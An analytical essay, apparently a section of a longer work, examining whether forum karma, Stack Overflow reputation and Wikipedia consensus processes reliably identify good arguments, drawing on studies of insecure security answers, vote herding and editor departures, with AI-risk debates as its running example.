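There is little evidence on whether karma tracks the value of posts within a topic. One analysis found a correlation of 0.47 (p = 0.24) between the logarithm of posts' karma and estimates of their impact. These figures imply a sample of about eight posts. A correlation of that size would mean karma accounts for about 22% of the variation in estimated impact, but with so few posts the true figure could easily be zero.

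### Critics without names

About ten people, writing anonymously as ConcernedEAs, published *Doing EA Better* (2023), a critique of more than 20,000 words. Most of them worked on existential risk. They argued that effective altruists welcome "shallow" criticism, such as a proposal to rate some intervention 12% higher, but resist "deep" criticism of the movement's methods, politics or prominent figures. They asked readers to vote based on whether the essay was useful, not whether they agreed with it.

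ConcernedEAs withheld their names mainly because of money. Most of them lived on insecure grants or on savings while they applied for funding, and they thought a deep critique would sharply reduce their chances of getting any. They believed funders were sincere in saying they welcomed disagreement, but did not trust them to keep to it, because they saw few critical projects get grants and heard grantmakers dismiss researchers as insufficiently "value-aligned". They also cited Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over a paper critical of the field. According to the essay, senior figures had tried to stop that paper from being published, largely for fear of offending funders. ConcernedEAs later said they would probably stay anonymous until people in the movement gave costly signals that deep public criticism would not damage a career.

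One reader asked the critics for a concrete example of a good deep critique that the movement had not properly considered. The essay's best candidate is a pseudonymous entry to a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. The entry warned about conflicts of interest and the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, but it did not win a prize. A related comment gave more reasons to be wary of him, and its author deleted it after heavy downvoting. FTX collapsed soon afterwards. The case is suggestive, but people remember the warnings that came true, and a contest entry can be right and still lose to better-argued ones. The downvoted comment is stronger evidence if, as the critics say, it was well supported.

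Allowing anonymous accounts brings a forum arguments that nobody would otherwise post, but it also makes them harder to assess. Readers couldn't tell whether any of the ten writers had just been refused a grant, or check how closely they worked together. The writers said that each had reached most of the criticisms independently, which would make their agreement more meaningful, but readers had to take that on trust too. Moderators could verify such details privately and vouch for them, but on this forum they answer to the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the institutions under criticism.

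Anonymity also removed the advantage of a respected name. Even so, the group's account has 413 karma in total, from the essay, the extracts it reposted and 14 comments. Voters therefore did not simply downvote the critique, although the total does not measure how many people agreed with it.

The essay first prompted more discussion. Within days, users were proposing and voting on reforms in *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, which referred to the essay. In one thread, suggestions for involving outside experts, such as inviting them to conferences or funding them to work on the movement's problems, scored between 6 and 9 points. Later that year, Wise (2023), in *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, summarised a project she had run with Ozzie Gooen, from a research institute, and Sam Donald, from Open Philanthropy, the funder whose influence the anonymous critics feared. About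 a dozen other people gave input. The FTX collapse had also given the movement reasons to consider reform, so it is unclear how much the essay contributed.

### A sceptic of near-term AGI

The user Yarrow has long argued on the forum that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is very unlikely to arrive soon. In *Yarrow's Quick takes*, Yarrow complained of feeling alienated because AGI had come to dominate both the forum and the movement.

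Yarrow says voters penalise arguments against near-term AGI, however well someone makes them. Yarrow reports losing karma for giving standard definitions of machine-learning terms, and for pointing out a methodological error that the Forecasting Research Institute later acknowledged and corrected. Other downvoted comments made claims that prominent AI researchers such as Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever had also made, and sometimes cited those researchers. Yarrow predicted that another user, whose opinions were more popular, would earn much less karma per post if they used a new account to argue just as carefully against near-term AGI.

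The other user accepted that people sometimes downvote correct comments, especially when the writer seems to belong to a rival camp. They thought voters were also reacting to arguments that the community had already answered and would have to answer again. They advised Yarrow to signal more clearly which objectionable views Yarrow did not hold. Yarrow thought this was a poor standard for a forum meant to find the truth, because it meant judging people by their apparent associations.

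Yarrow also argued that in a controversial debate, people who downvote what looks like bad reasoning will mostly be downvoting views they disagree with. People tend to find flaws more easily in conclusions they reject. But if voters stopped judging reasoning, karma would no longer help anyone find good arguments. The comment about the forecasting error is a more useful test than the disputed claims, because both camps could eventually agree that it was right. Comparing the scores of such comments with those of equally correct comments that favoured short timelines would show whether Yarrow's experience reflects a general pattern.

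By Yarrow's own count, three of the roughly five people they had long exchanges with over two months changed their minds in some significant way. The sample is tiny, comes from memory, and includes only people who were willing to keep talking. Still, readers who downvote the view at a glance might take it more seriously in conversation.

In *Invitation for bets*, Yarrow offered to bet that Anthropic's revenue would grow more slowly over the following year than over the previous three, that the AI industry was in a bubble, and that language models would not automate much work in the near term. They would also bet against AGI arriving within five to ten years, and against there being 100,000 fully autonomous vehicles on North American roads within three years.

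The clearest numbers come from October 2026, after Anthropic filed to go public. Its revenue had grown 112-fold from 2023 to 2025. Another 112-fold increase would bring it to $514 billion in 2027, and Yarrow offered to bet $20 that it would not reach even half that, $257 billion. So far, growth has not slowed. Reuters reported revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with about $13 billion on the same trend. That counts against the earlier forecast of slower growth, although the outcome of any bet would depend on its exact terms. Yarrow's 2027 forecast looks much safer, because Anthropic itself reportedly expected only $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028.

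The other forecasts are harder to score. Yarrow intended the bubble bet to be longer-term and gave no threshold for how much automation would count. The forecasts about AGI and autonomous vehicles are not due yet.

Yarrow's least successful prediction was that language models would not become good at "all sorts of specific tasks". By October, Yarrow accepted that they had become important in coding and some mathematics. Yarrow described these as niches that suit the models unusually well, but coding is a large field to call a niche.

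None of this shows whether the downvotes were fair. A well-reasoned forecast can fail, and a correct definition deserves no downvotes even if its author is wrong about AGI. Scores on such posts are hard to interpret because voters who thought Yarrow underestimated AI were right about coding and some mathematics but may turn out to be wrong about revenue in 2027.

### Opinions on a public scale

The forum also holds debate weeks, when readers can mark their positions on a visible scale in response to one question, such as whether to pause AI development or how much priority to give the welfare of AI systems. Howard's poll used the same kind of scale. Unlike karma, the scale gives each person one marker regardless of reputation, and people can disagree without taking points from anyone.

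Opinion polls also make opinions more public than votes do. Markers carry users' initials, so someone who depends on a grant from an organisation that opposes a pause may prefer not to answer. An average of the markers would then leave out the people with the most to lose by answering.

The software records changes of position, but these are an imperfect measure of persuasion. Two of the twelve commenters in Howard's poll visibly moved, one from 90% agreement to 80% and the other from 80% to 90%, so an average would show no movement even though both had reconsidered. A single line also can't show how sure people are. Someone near the middle might be confident in a moderate view or have no idea, and users have repeatedly asked the staff for a way to show the difference.

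Seeing other people's poll markers could change where readers place their own. If readers move towards the crowd from both sides, the markers bunch together while the average stays the same. A strong argument for one side should instead move people mostly in one direction. But a popular argument and a popular position can move people in the same direction, so direction alone can't distinguish persuasion from herding.

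Counting moves also misses people whom the crowd influenced before they first placed a marker. Suppose the first 20 people average 80% agreement, and the next 80 would average 50% if they answered privately. The overall average should then be 56%. If each later person instead places their marker a fifth of the way from their private answer to the displayed average, the result is about 58%, although nobody has moved a marker. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that mild herding would distort the average only slightly. The distortion would be larger if the early voters were more extreme or the later ones more easily swayed.

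The forum could test this by hiding other people's markers from a random half of readers until they had placed their own. The difference between the two groups' first answers would measure the influence of seeing where others stood. To measure the influence of arguments, the forum could hide the markers from some readers all week and ask them again at the end. Keeping these readers' names off the scale as well would show whether people with jobs or grants at stake answer differently when they are anonymous.

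## Reputation points and answer quality on Stack Exchange

Nobody can yet check whether the highest-scoring arguments about AI on LessWrong or the EA Forum are right. Researchers can more easily check answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Its oldest site, Stack Overflow, has covered programming since 2008, and anyone can test many of its answers by running the code. Researchers can also compare votes with safety in answers about computer security, where bad advice can seem to work for years before an attacker exploits it.

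### Points and what they unlock

Every user starts with 1 point of reputation. Most of the rest comes from answers:

| Event | Change in reputation |
|---|---|
| Someone upvotes your answer | +10 |
| The asker accepts your answer | +15 |
| Someone downvotes your answer | −2 |
| You downvote someone else's answer | −1 |

Under these rules, reputation is easier to gain than to lose. An answer with one upvote and four downvotes has a score of −3, but its author still gains 2 points. Users also lose one point for each answer they downvote, even a dangerous one, though this matters little to anyone with thousands of points. Stack Overflow's *Important reputation rule changes* (2010) explains that this deduction is meant to discourage downvotes.

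Users need 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote, according to Stack Overflow (2025). A newcomer can reach the first threshold with two upvotes on an answer and the second with thirteen. At 20,000 points, a "trusted user" can edit or delete other people's posts. Since October 2025, users below the voting thresholds have also had up to five "free votes" a week, which count towards a post's score but give its author no reputation.

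On Stack Exchange, every eligible user's vote counts for one point, regardless of reputation, whereas on LessWrong votes gain weight with karma. Two experts on Stack Overflow who notice a mistake can't outvote ten beginners who miss it, but they can leave a comment or write a better answer.

The software lists answers by score, highest first. The person who asked the question can also accept one answer, which is marked with a green tick. Until 2021, the accepted answer normally stayed at the top even if others had higher scores.

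### Votes on security advice

Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, tested whether any of these signals help programmers find safe code. They searched Stack Overflow answers for Java code that seemed to use security functions and found 25,855 pieces. To get a manageable sample, they kept only code that appeared more than once in nearly the same form, which left 8,690.

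The researchers then read all the code and classified it using fixed rules. They counted code as insecure if, for example, it used the broken hash function MD5 or contained an encryption key written directly into the program. Most of the code was unrelated to security. The rest came from 1,429 answers, of which 644, or 45%, were insecure.

Answers about SSL and TLS did worst, with 355 of 505 insecure. These protocols encrypt a connection and check that the server is genuine. An app that can't verify a server's certificate won't connect, and the quickest fix is code that accepts every certificate. That removes the error but lets anyone who can intercept the connection pose as the server.

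| | Secure answers (785) | Insecure answers (644) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |
| Mean views of the page | 18,713 | 36,580 | 0.0015 |
| Mean number of comments | 2 | 3 | 0.02 |
| Mean reputation of author | 18,654 | 14,678 | 0.02 |
| Share accepted by the asker | 38% | 37% | – |

In the first row, insecure answers had almost three times the average score because a few of them were very popular. The p-value comes from a test that compares ranks, so extreme scores hardly affect it. In samples of this size, a p-value of 0.97 means that a randomly chosen secure answer outscores a randomly chosen insecure one almost exactly half the time, counting ties as half. Voters did not prefer insecure code in general, and their scores did not indicate which code was safe.

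Acceptance was no better a guide to security, since 45% of accepted answers were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Scores differed reliably between secure and insecure code in only one of the five categories of security code, random number generation, where insecure answers averaged 21 points and secure answers averaged 1. That category held only about 2% of the answers.

The comparison pools answers to different questions, but a programmer usually chooses between answers to the same question, where scores might be a better guide. The insecure answers were also on pages with twice as many views, so they had more potential voters. The researchers counted an answer as "secure" if its code broke none of their rules, so some of those answers may have other flaws.

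Hindsight also makes some voters look worse than they were. Four of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 relied on TLS 1.0, before researchers showed how to attack it in 2011. But hindsight doesn't excuse everything, since answers using MD5 peaked in 2014, two years after the Flame malware had exploited MD5's weakness.

### What a high reputation was worth

Fischer and colleagues conclude that readers can't use reputation to identify trustworthy security advice. People who wrote secure answers had more reputation than people who wrote insecure ones, but the difference was tiny. In a random pair of one secure and one insecure answer, the secure answer would come from the person with the higher reputation about 53 or 54 times in 100.

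Trusted users did a little better. Of their 208 answers, 71 (34%) were insecure, while the figure for everyone else works out at 47%. That gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if the answers were independent, but many are near-copies of each other. The paper's introduction gives a different count for trusted users, 26 insecure answers out of 72, which reduces the gap to about 9 points and means it could easily be chance. On either count, about a third of trusted users' answers were insecure.

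One likely reason is that the site adds up points from every subject. An Android expert with 17,700 points, enough to be in the top 2% of users, posted nine insecure pieces of code, apparently without knowing it. The researchers suggest giving users a separate score for each of their main topics. The same change might help on forums about AI risk, where karma also combines every subject.

Points also reward repetition, because an author who pastes the same code under several questions can earn upvotes each time. The largest group of nearly identical insecure answers contained 32, and askers had accepted 13 of them. Only one answer warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, six had a comment about the danger, and the other 25 had no warning. A programmer who found the same advice under several questions could easily have mistaken the repetition for independent confirmation.

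An earlier study, *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), traced insecure code from the site to 196,403 Android apps. Among the insecure answers that ended up in apps, the ones with a security warning had higher scores than the ones without. The warnings did not necessarily raise the scores, since popular answers have more readers who might notice a problem, but they evidently did not lead voters to reject the answers either.

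### Position, length and the green tick

Voters who can't judge an answer, or don't have time to, may rely on cues on the page. In *The myopia of crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017) looked for such shortcuts in roughly 35 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities over about five years. For each vote, they reconstructed how the answers looked just before it was cast. They then built a statistical model to predict which answer would get the vote, based on features such as its place on the page, length, score, age and author's reputation.

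Voters most strongly favoured answers near the top of the page and answers that made up a large share of the page's text. The author's reputation made little difference. As the number of answers rose from 2 to 20, both preferences generally grew stronger and votes became easier to predict. With enough answers, a model that used only their order did about as well as the full model. One that used only the score, the green tick and the author's reputation tended to do worse over the same range, although neither simple model was consistently better when the researchers averaged over all votes. Hiding scores would not remove the influence of position if the software still sorted answers by score.

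The effect of an answer's position is hard to study in records like these, because good answers ought to rise to the top and attract votes there. Burghardt and colleagues found stronger evidence that the green tick, which marks an accepted answer, influences voters. Voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although they learned from the tick only that one person liked the answer. During those years, however, acceptance also moved an answer to the top of the page, so the tick and the position often changed together and the researchers had to separate their effects statistically.

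*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) avoids this problem with an experiment. Researchers built an imitation of Stack Exchange and recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They put the answers in an arbitrary order, so the top one was no better on average than the rest. Moving an answer up even slightly could make people up to 30% more likely to choose it, compared with random ordering. Votes also fell off down the page much as they do on the real site, where better answers should be higher up. This suggests position accounts for much of the real pattern too, though paid workers may read less carefully than people who need the answer.

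A second possible explanation for the results on long pages is that people who arrive after many answers have accumulated vote less carefully than those who arrive early. Under either explanation, votes may be least reliable where most people see them, because the questions with the most answers also tend to have the most readers.

### When a good answer goes out of date

An answer's score is a running total, and people who upvoted an answer in 2010 rarely come back to reconsider. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined what happens after a reader points out that an answer is obsolete. They collected 52,177 answers with comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "outdated". This keyword search was right about three times in four, so they also checked answers by hand until they had 669 that were obsolete.

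Users had updated only 20.5% of those 669, and in 6.3% of cases they had added a new answer. When users reacted, they took 118 days on average. In the larger set, readers raised the problem within a day of posting in 58.4% of cases, which suggests that most of these answers were already obsolete when posted.

About 44% of the answers in the larger set were accepted. The researchers found no askers who had changed which answer they accepted. The complete absence of such changes suggests that the site's public data may not record them.

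Zhang and colleagues did not measure scores, so their study can't show how often obsolete answers stay on top, but such answers could stay there for a long time. If an answer earned 300 points before its method stopped working and now earns none, a newer, correct answer that gains 3 points a month would need more than eight years to catch up. Downvotes would speed this up, but the voter loses a point of reputation for each one.

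Readers who check the comments as well as the score do better, because comments can contain corrections that aren't reflected in the score used to sort the page. In 45% of the hand-checked cases, a comment supplied the updated solution. Most comments about obsolescence were the highest-ranked comment under their answer.

In 2021, as part of a project on outdated answers, the company stopped pinning the accepted answer to the top, a change users had requested since 2013. After a test on Stack Overflow, staff reported "no negative repercussions" and made the change permanent. Other sites in the network could choose whether to adopt it. The absence of harm doesn't show that more readers left with correct code.

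Burghardt and colleagues found that before an answer was accepted, voters' choices depended less on position and length than askers' did. This makes the top-voted answer a somewhat better guide than the accepted one, and is a reason to expect some improvement from the change. Voters sometimes strongly prefer a different answer from the one the asker accepted. In February 2026, 21 users earned a badge for an answer with more than twice the score of a well-liked accepted one, according to Stack Overflow (2026). For security advice, though, Fischer and colleagues' results suggest that the change replaced one uninformative signal with another.

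Old scores may now change even more slowly because the site is much less active. *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个* (Huxiu, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, counts 1,304 new questions in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014. It attributes the decline to AI coding tools and strict moderation, noting that users closed or downvoted nearly half of newcomers' questions. A company executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) replied that people now reach the same knowledge in other ways. Even if that is true, a programmer who gets an old answer through an AI assistant has less opportunity to vote on it.

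### From code to AI risk

The security results are discouraging for forums on AI risk because Stack Overflow's voters could test whether an answer worked, and this didn't help them pick out secure code. A programmer who pastes in an answer sees within seconds whether the error message has gone but may never find out whether the code lets in an attacker, so voters probably rewarded answers that fixed the error, whether or not they were secure.

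Readers of an argument about AI risk can likewise see whether it is clear, well informed and fair to its opponents, but not whether its forecast is right. If they vote on what they can see, persuasive arguments for and against catastrophe can both earn high karma, even though at least one of them is wrong. Evidence from current systems can also mislead readers. Just as code that runs can still be faulty, a model that behaves well in today's tests may not do so once it is more capable. A model that misbehaves today may have a fault that developers can easily fix.

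Stack Overflow's voters also dealt with easier questions than those AI risk raises. For most of its history, the site closed questions that had no single right answer, and it fully opened to them only in February 2026. The studies of its votes all use data from before that change, when the site would probably have closed the central questions about AI risk.

Researchers could still run a version of the security study on LessWrong or the EA Forum. They could collect old comments with predictions that events have since settled, such as when AI models would be able to write most of a company's code, and exclude votes cast after the outcome. Comparing the karma and agreement scores of right and wrong predictions within the same thread would avoid pooling answers to different questions. Higher scores for right predictions would not prove that the same voters are right about extinction, but if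 right predictions did not score higher, that would be a reason to trust the voters' scores less.

Voters on a small forum may well judge quality better than those on Stack Overflow. Many programmers reach Stack Overflow from a search engine, want a fix and leave, while people who read LessWrong or the Alignment Forum often come for the arguments, and some have spent years on the subject. If the higher count for trusted users is correct, experience helped even on Stack Overflow, where most of it was unrelated to security.

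Shorter threads, such as LessWrong's, should help too, since voters relied less on an answer's position when there were fewer answers. Stack Exchange's "meta" boards, where users debate how their own site should work, are the closest thing in the data to a small forum of regulars. Voters there paid less attention to how much of the page an answer filled, but they still favoured the answers at the top.

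Careful reading helps most when specialists know something that other readers don't. Security experts know which hash functions attackers have broken, and can prove it to a sceptic. Machine-learning researchers have similar knowledge about how current models work, so their votes should count for more on a claim about training methods. Specialists disagree about whether advanced AI will escape human control, and no demonstration has yet settled the question.

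## Wikipedia's consensus without vote counting

The editors of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI have to decide how much space to give people who expect machines to escape human control and people who don't, but they don't have to decide who is right. Contributors have no karma, and they are not supposed to settle disputes by counting votes. According to Wikipedia's policy on consensus, the quality of an argument matters more than whether a majority or a minority holds it, and "I just don't like it" usually carries no weight.

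### Experts from outside the site

*Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023) describes the three core rules that Wikipedia editors work under. Under the neutrality rule, an article should represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion. The other two rules require editors to cite reliable published sources and forbid them to add their own research. A leading AI researcher who edits an article therefore needs a source as much as a student does.

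Under these rules, the outside journals, publishers and newspapers that Wikipedia's editors accept as reliable determine who counts as an expert. Editors generally treat forum posts as self-published and accept them mainly from established experts who have published on the subject elsewhere. Paul Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky might qualify because of who wrote it, but not because of a high karma score on LessWrong.

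Published sources can still misrepresent what experts think, because people who find a question silly rarely write about it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried about extinction and 700 are not. If 20% of the worried researchers publish about it and 3% of the others do, editors will find 60 worried authors and 21 unworried ones. An article that followed those proportions would give sceptics about a quarter of the space, although they are 70% of the field. The numbers are invented, and the bias could run the other way if journals rejected papers about extinction.

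### From the talk page to a closer

Every article has a talk page, where editors discuss changes. If one editor adds a sentence and another removes it, the old version normally stays until they agree. If they can't, any editor can open a request for comment by posting a neutrally worded question. A bot lists the request on central noticeboards and notifies some of the editors who have volunteered to answer such questions.

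The discussion runs for 30 days by default. An experienced editor who took no part in it, called the closer, may then read it all and decide the outcome. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, the closer usually states whether there is a consensus for or against the proposal, or none, and gives reasons in a few sentences. Like LessWrong's moderators, closers have a good deal of discretion, but they use it to settle a question about a text rather than to decide how often someone may post.

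Vote counts matter more in practice than Wikipedia's policy suggests. Steinsson writes that consensus usually takes about two-thirds of the votes, and that the votes should show some knowledge of the site's rules. Jane Im, Amy Zhang and two colleagues found a polling section in about half of all requests for comment. Several editors who close these discussions told the researchers that they pay less attention to votes without reasons, partly because one person can vote from several accounts.

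### Requests that nobody resolves

The researchers collected 7,316 requests from 2011 to 2017, which Im (2018) released as a dataset called *rfc.sql*. Zhang (2019), in *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion*, gives the results in detail. The researchers could trace the outcome of 7,087 requests:

| How the request ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A closer wrote a decision | 4,086 | 57.7% |
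| Someone ended it informally, for example because everyone agreed | 672 | 9.5% |
| It went stale, and a bot removed it from the lists | 2,329 | 32.9% |

The share of requests that went stale is probably slightly higher than the share of disputes that stayed unresolved. The researchers read 40 requests that had no formal decision and found two in which everyone seemed to agree but had left the bot to end the requests.

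To find out why the others failed, they also interviewed ten of the most frequent closers. Some requests began with a vague or slanted question. In others, a few people with a long history of quarrels argued until newcomers gave up. Closers avoided obscure subjects they would have had to study first, and the hardest discussions could take them several hours over more than one day. One closer who had ruled on a fight between two large factions said people later held the ruling against them when they applied for a role on the site. Another left the angriest disputes to Wikipedia's "big names".

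When a request goes stale, the side that prefers the old text wins by default, because changing the text requires consensus. That gives its supporters a reason to prolong a discussion, since long and bitter threads discourage closers. The researchers did not test whether anyone prolongs discussions on purpose, but in their data, requests with more comments were more likely to go stale, while those with more experienced participants were more likely to end in a decision.

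A small number of editors also make a large share of the decisions. Over the seven years, 759 people closed requests, more than half of them only once. The busiest closed 352, or nearly 9% of all formal decisions. In MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, Zhang blames a shortage of people willing to do this difficult work. Editors on the losing side can challenge a closer's decision, but a list that two editors maintain by hand contains only 80 reviews. Reviewers upheld 40% of those decisions and changed 25%.

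The process does bring in outsiders. On average, 56.5% of the people who answered a request had never edited that talk page before.

### How one camp left

Steinsson argues that English Wikipedia changed its position on pseudoscience and conspiracy theories without rewriting its neutrality rule, because one side in the argument about that rule gradually left. He classified the opening sections of 63 articles on topics that people had linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, as they stood at the end of every year up to 2020. His five-step scale runs from treating a fringe view as normal to stating flatly that it is wrong.

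Older articles tended to start out fairly permissive toward fringe views and become less so, while newer ones tended to start out fairly strict. None of the 63 articles became more favorable to a fringe view. The article on homeopathy once reported what advocates and critics said, but by 2020 it opened by calling homeopathy pseudoscientific.

Both camps claimed to be following the neutrality rule. One thought neutrality meant describing a controversy without taking sides, and accepted a wide range of sources. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and wrote the rule, had intended something close to this. The other camp thought that giving views proportionate weight required editors to side with strong sources and state well-established findings as facts. Steinsson calls the camps "pro-fringe" and "anti-fringe", although the pro-fringe camp, which lost, also included conservatives who objected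 to coverage of American politics.

The anti-fringe camp won some important early disputes. Wikipedia's elected arbitrators ruled on fights over climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006, and mostly penalised the camp's opponents, officially for their behaviour. Between 2005 and 2008, a fairly small group of experienced editors, many of them from the anti-fringe camp, wrote guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medicine. *Templates and sovereignty* describes something similar across five language editions, where a relatively small group of users created many of the most important rules and claimed that their decisions reflected community consensus.

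Each win made the next one easier. Experienced editors know the procedures and are more likely to become administrators, so a camp that keeps its veterans gains influence. A larger camp can also avoid penalties more easily, because five editors who want to remove a sentence can take turns, while a lone opponent who keeps restoring it soon breaks the limit on repeated reversals. As the list of unreliable sources grew, the losing camp also had less material it could cite. Some of its members broke the new rules and were banned, some adapted, and others gave up. Several of those who left complained of bias and of a cabal they saw no point in fighting.

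Under the two-thirds convention, departures alone can change an outcome. Suppose 100 people regularly vote on which sources to allow, and 60 of them want to ban a newspaper. That is less than two-thirds, so the ban fails. If 15 opponents and five supporters then leave the site, the supporters have 55 of 80 votes, or 69%, and the ban passes although nobody has changed their mind. Steinsson thinks this is roughly what happened with the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid. Editors had argued about such sources for years, but they didn't ban it as a source for facts until 2017, when many of the people who had blocked earlier bans were gone. Over the next four years they banned 38 more sources.

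His evidence for the departures is uneven. He identified some members of each camp from disciplinary cases and arbitration rulings, where people facing a ban are bound to be overrepresented. His better evidence comes from following people who had voted in a sample of site-wide votes about fringe topics. Those on the pro-fringe side stopped editing, cut back or were banned at a higher rate than those on the other side.

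Steinsson also considers other explanations. The change began long before the political shocks of 2016, so they can't be the main cause. Newcomers with different opinions are also an unlikely cause, because veterans tend to train them or drive them out. A gradual change of mind among the people who stayed is harder to rule out. He counters that many of them voted the same way for years, but he can't test what would have happened if the losing camp had stayed too.

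### Better articles, fewer kinds of editor

This history is relevant to AI risk because it shows how dissent can disappear from a site where users can't score or downvote comments. Other editors interpreted a rule in a way that made the losing editors' contributions unacceptable, and many of the losing editors eventually stopped contributing.

This almost certainly made Wikipedia more accurate on homeopathy. Readers who want to know whether a treatment works are better off with the evidence than with a polite account of both sides. If settled questions stayed open for as long as someone objected, editors would have little time for other work.

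Sanger sees the same history as a loss. Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, his list of proposed reforms, describes consensus on Wikipedia as a fiction that "hides legitimate dissent under a false veneer of unanimity". In *End decision making by consensus*, he recalls losing enthusiasm for the idea within the project's first year because some people refused to let others have a fair say. One can reject his view of neutrality and still accept part of this complaint. An editor who was wrong about homeopathy may have been right that a sentence in a politician's biography was badly sourced, and after he left, perhaps nobody noticed the problem.

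The process does not always favour accuracy either. Steinsson points out that Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules but lent credence to pseudohistory and to rhetoric against gay and transgender people. The rules gave an advantage to whichever camp established its interpretation first. Outsiders can use medical trials to judge which camp was right about homeopathy. If sceptics or believers in AI risk drove the other side away, there would not yet be similar evidence to show whether the articles had improved.

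### Awards at random

Steinsson's account depends on winners becoming more active as well as losers leaving. Field experiments support part of that. Wikipedia's editors sometimes thank each other with "barnstars", small badges that anyone can post on another editor's page. In a study reported in 2012, Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt gave barnstars to randomly chosen editors from the most productive 1%. The award raised their output by 60% compared with similar editors who didn't get one, and made them six times as likely to receive further barnstars from others.

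In experiments on early success reported in 2014, van de Rijt and colleagues gave money to new projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter, favourable ratings to reviews on Epinions, awards to Wikipedia editors and signatures to petitions on Change.org, choosing the recipients at random. The recipients went on to do better than the others on all four sites, but larger gifts added little further benefit.

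Recognition can therefore keep editors working and attract more recognition, even when they got it by luck. The editors in the first experiment were already among the most committed, so newcomers could respond quite differently. The awards were also unrelated to which side an editor took in an argument. These experiments didn't test whether winning a dispute encourages an editor much as a barnstar does, though that is plausible.

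### Politically mixed groups of editors

*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2019) examined about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science, and found that politically mixed groups wrote better articles than like-minded ones. This is what we would expect if losing one camp makes a site worse.

They estimated each editor's politics from how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism versus American liberalism. Scores run from −1 (only liberal articles) to +1 (only conservative ones), and editors who had written little on either scored near zero. A group's polarisation is the variance of its members' scores, which is high when the group contains committed editors from both ends. They measured quality with a program that sorts articles into Wikipedia's six grades, from "stub"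 to "featured article".

More polarised groups had better articles in all three fields, even after the researchers allowed for length, number of edits and number of editors. In politics, one extra unit of polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by almost 19. In social issues and science, it roughly doubled them.

The effect is smaller than the figure of 19 suggests. If the unit is one point on the variance scale, it is the largest variance possible, with half the editors at each extreme. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A group more polarised by 0.04 would have about 12% better odds of a higher grade in politics and about 2% better in science.

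The measure of political opinion is also weak, because someone who writes a lot about conservatism may be one of its critics. The researchers surveyed editors to check the measure, but could compare scores with party loyalty for only 28 people. The correlation was 0.35, so party loyalty accounted for about 12% of the variation in the scores. The program that graded articles picked the right grade 63% of the time, and it was trained on editors' own ratings rather than on fact checks. Editors also chose what to work on, and people who are willing to cooperate with opponents may simply be better editors. If so, assigning opponents to an article at random might not improve it.

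The talk pages suggest how disagreement might help. Polarised groups argued more, about fewer subjects and in more varied language, and cited Wikipedia's rules more often. Their discussions were less abusive. Balance seems to have mattered, because editors who argued alone against a like-minded group described angrier conflicts that often ended in bans. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, likewise counts political division among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength.

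Shi and colleagues' results don't contradict Steinsson's. Liberals and conservatives can disagree about taxes while agreeing that homeopathy doesn't work, and an article can earn a high grade without being accurate. Unlike forums, Wikipedia has only one article on each subject, so opponents who want to influence it have to share the text. A sceptic who is tired of LessWrong can write somewhere else, and the two sides never have to agree on wording.

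### The article on AI risk

Wikipedia's article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* once carried a warning, dated May 2018, that it read like a personal or argumentative essay. Such a warning means that an editor thinks the article argues for a position instead of summarizing published sources, whether or not the argument is right.

The opening of that version called the risk a hypothesis, but then stated in Wikipedia's own voice that people dominate other species because of their brains, so a machine with greater intelligence might be hard to control. By May 2023, Wikipedia had attributed this reasoning to an "existential risk ('x-risk') school". The change helped sceptics somewhat, since readers could now tell that the argument belonged to one camp, although that camp still had the most prominent place on the page.

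Suppose an editor adds to the article's opening that most AI researchers dismiss the risk, citing an interview with one famous sceptic. A second editor removes the sentence because one person's interview can't establish what most researchers think. On the talk page, the first editor produces newspaper articles about three other sceptics. These support "some researchers disagree", but under Wikipedia's rules the editor would need a published survey to claim "most".

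They then disagree about whether the weaker sentence belongs in the opening, and one of them requests comments. Eight people want to leave it out because they think the sceptics are obviously wrong. Four want to include it and cite the newspaper articles and a book. A closer who follows the policy should discount the eight, because they argued about AI rather than sources, and the sentence goes in. If the same people had voted on it as a forum comment, with each vote counting equally, it would have ended at −4. But if no closer takes up the request, the old text, which doesn't mention the sceptics, stays.

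The article's content then depends heavily on which sources editors accept. If they accepted only journals and major conferences, as they might on a medical question, both sides would lose much of their best-known material, because so much of this debate has taken place on forums and blogs. Reviewers for those journals and conferences would then have more influence over the article than anyone on its talk page.

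## Names, prestige and chance in peer review

Wikipedia's editors rely on journals and conferences to decide whose arguments count as expert opinion. Those venues use peer review, in which an editor or conference organiser sends each manuscript to a few specialists, who recommend whether to accept it. Unlike most people who vote on a forum, these reviewers are supposed to read the whole text and give reasons. They usually write their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. Researchers have run large randomized experiments on peer review, which makes it a good place to look for evidence on whether expertise and care protect people from herding and from the influence of famous names.

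### One paper, several names

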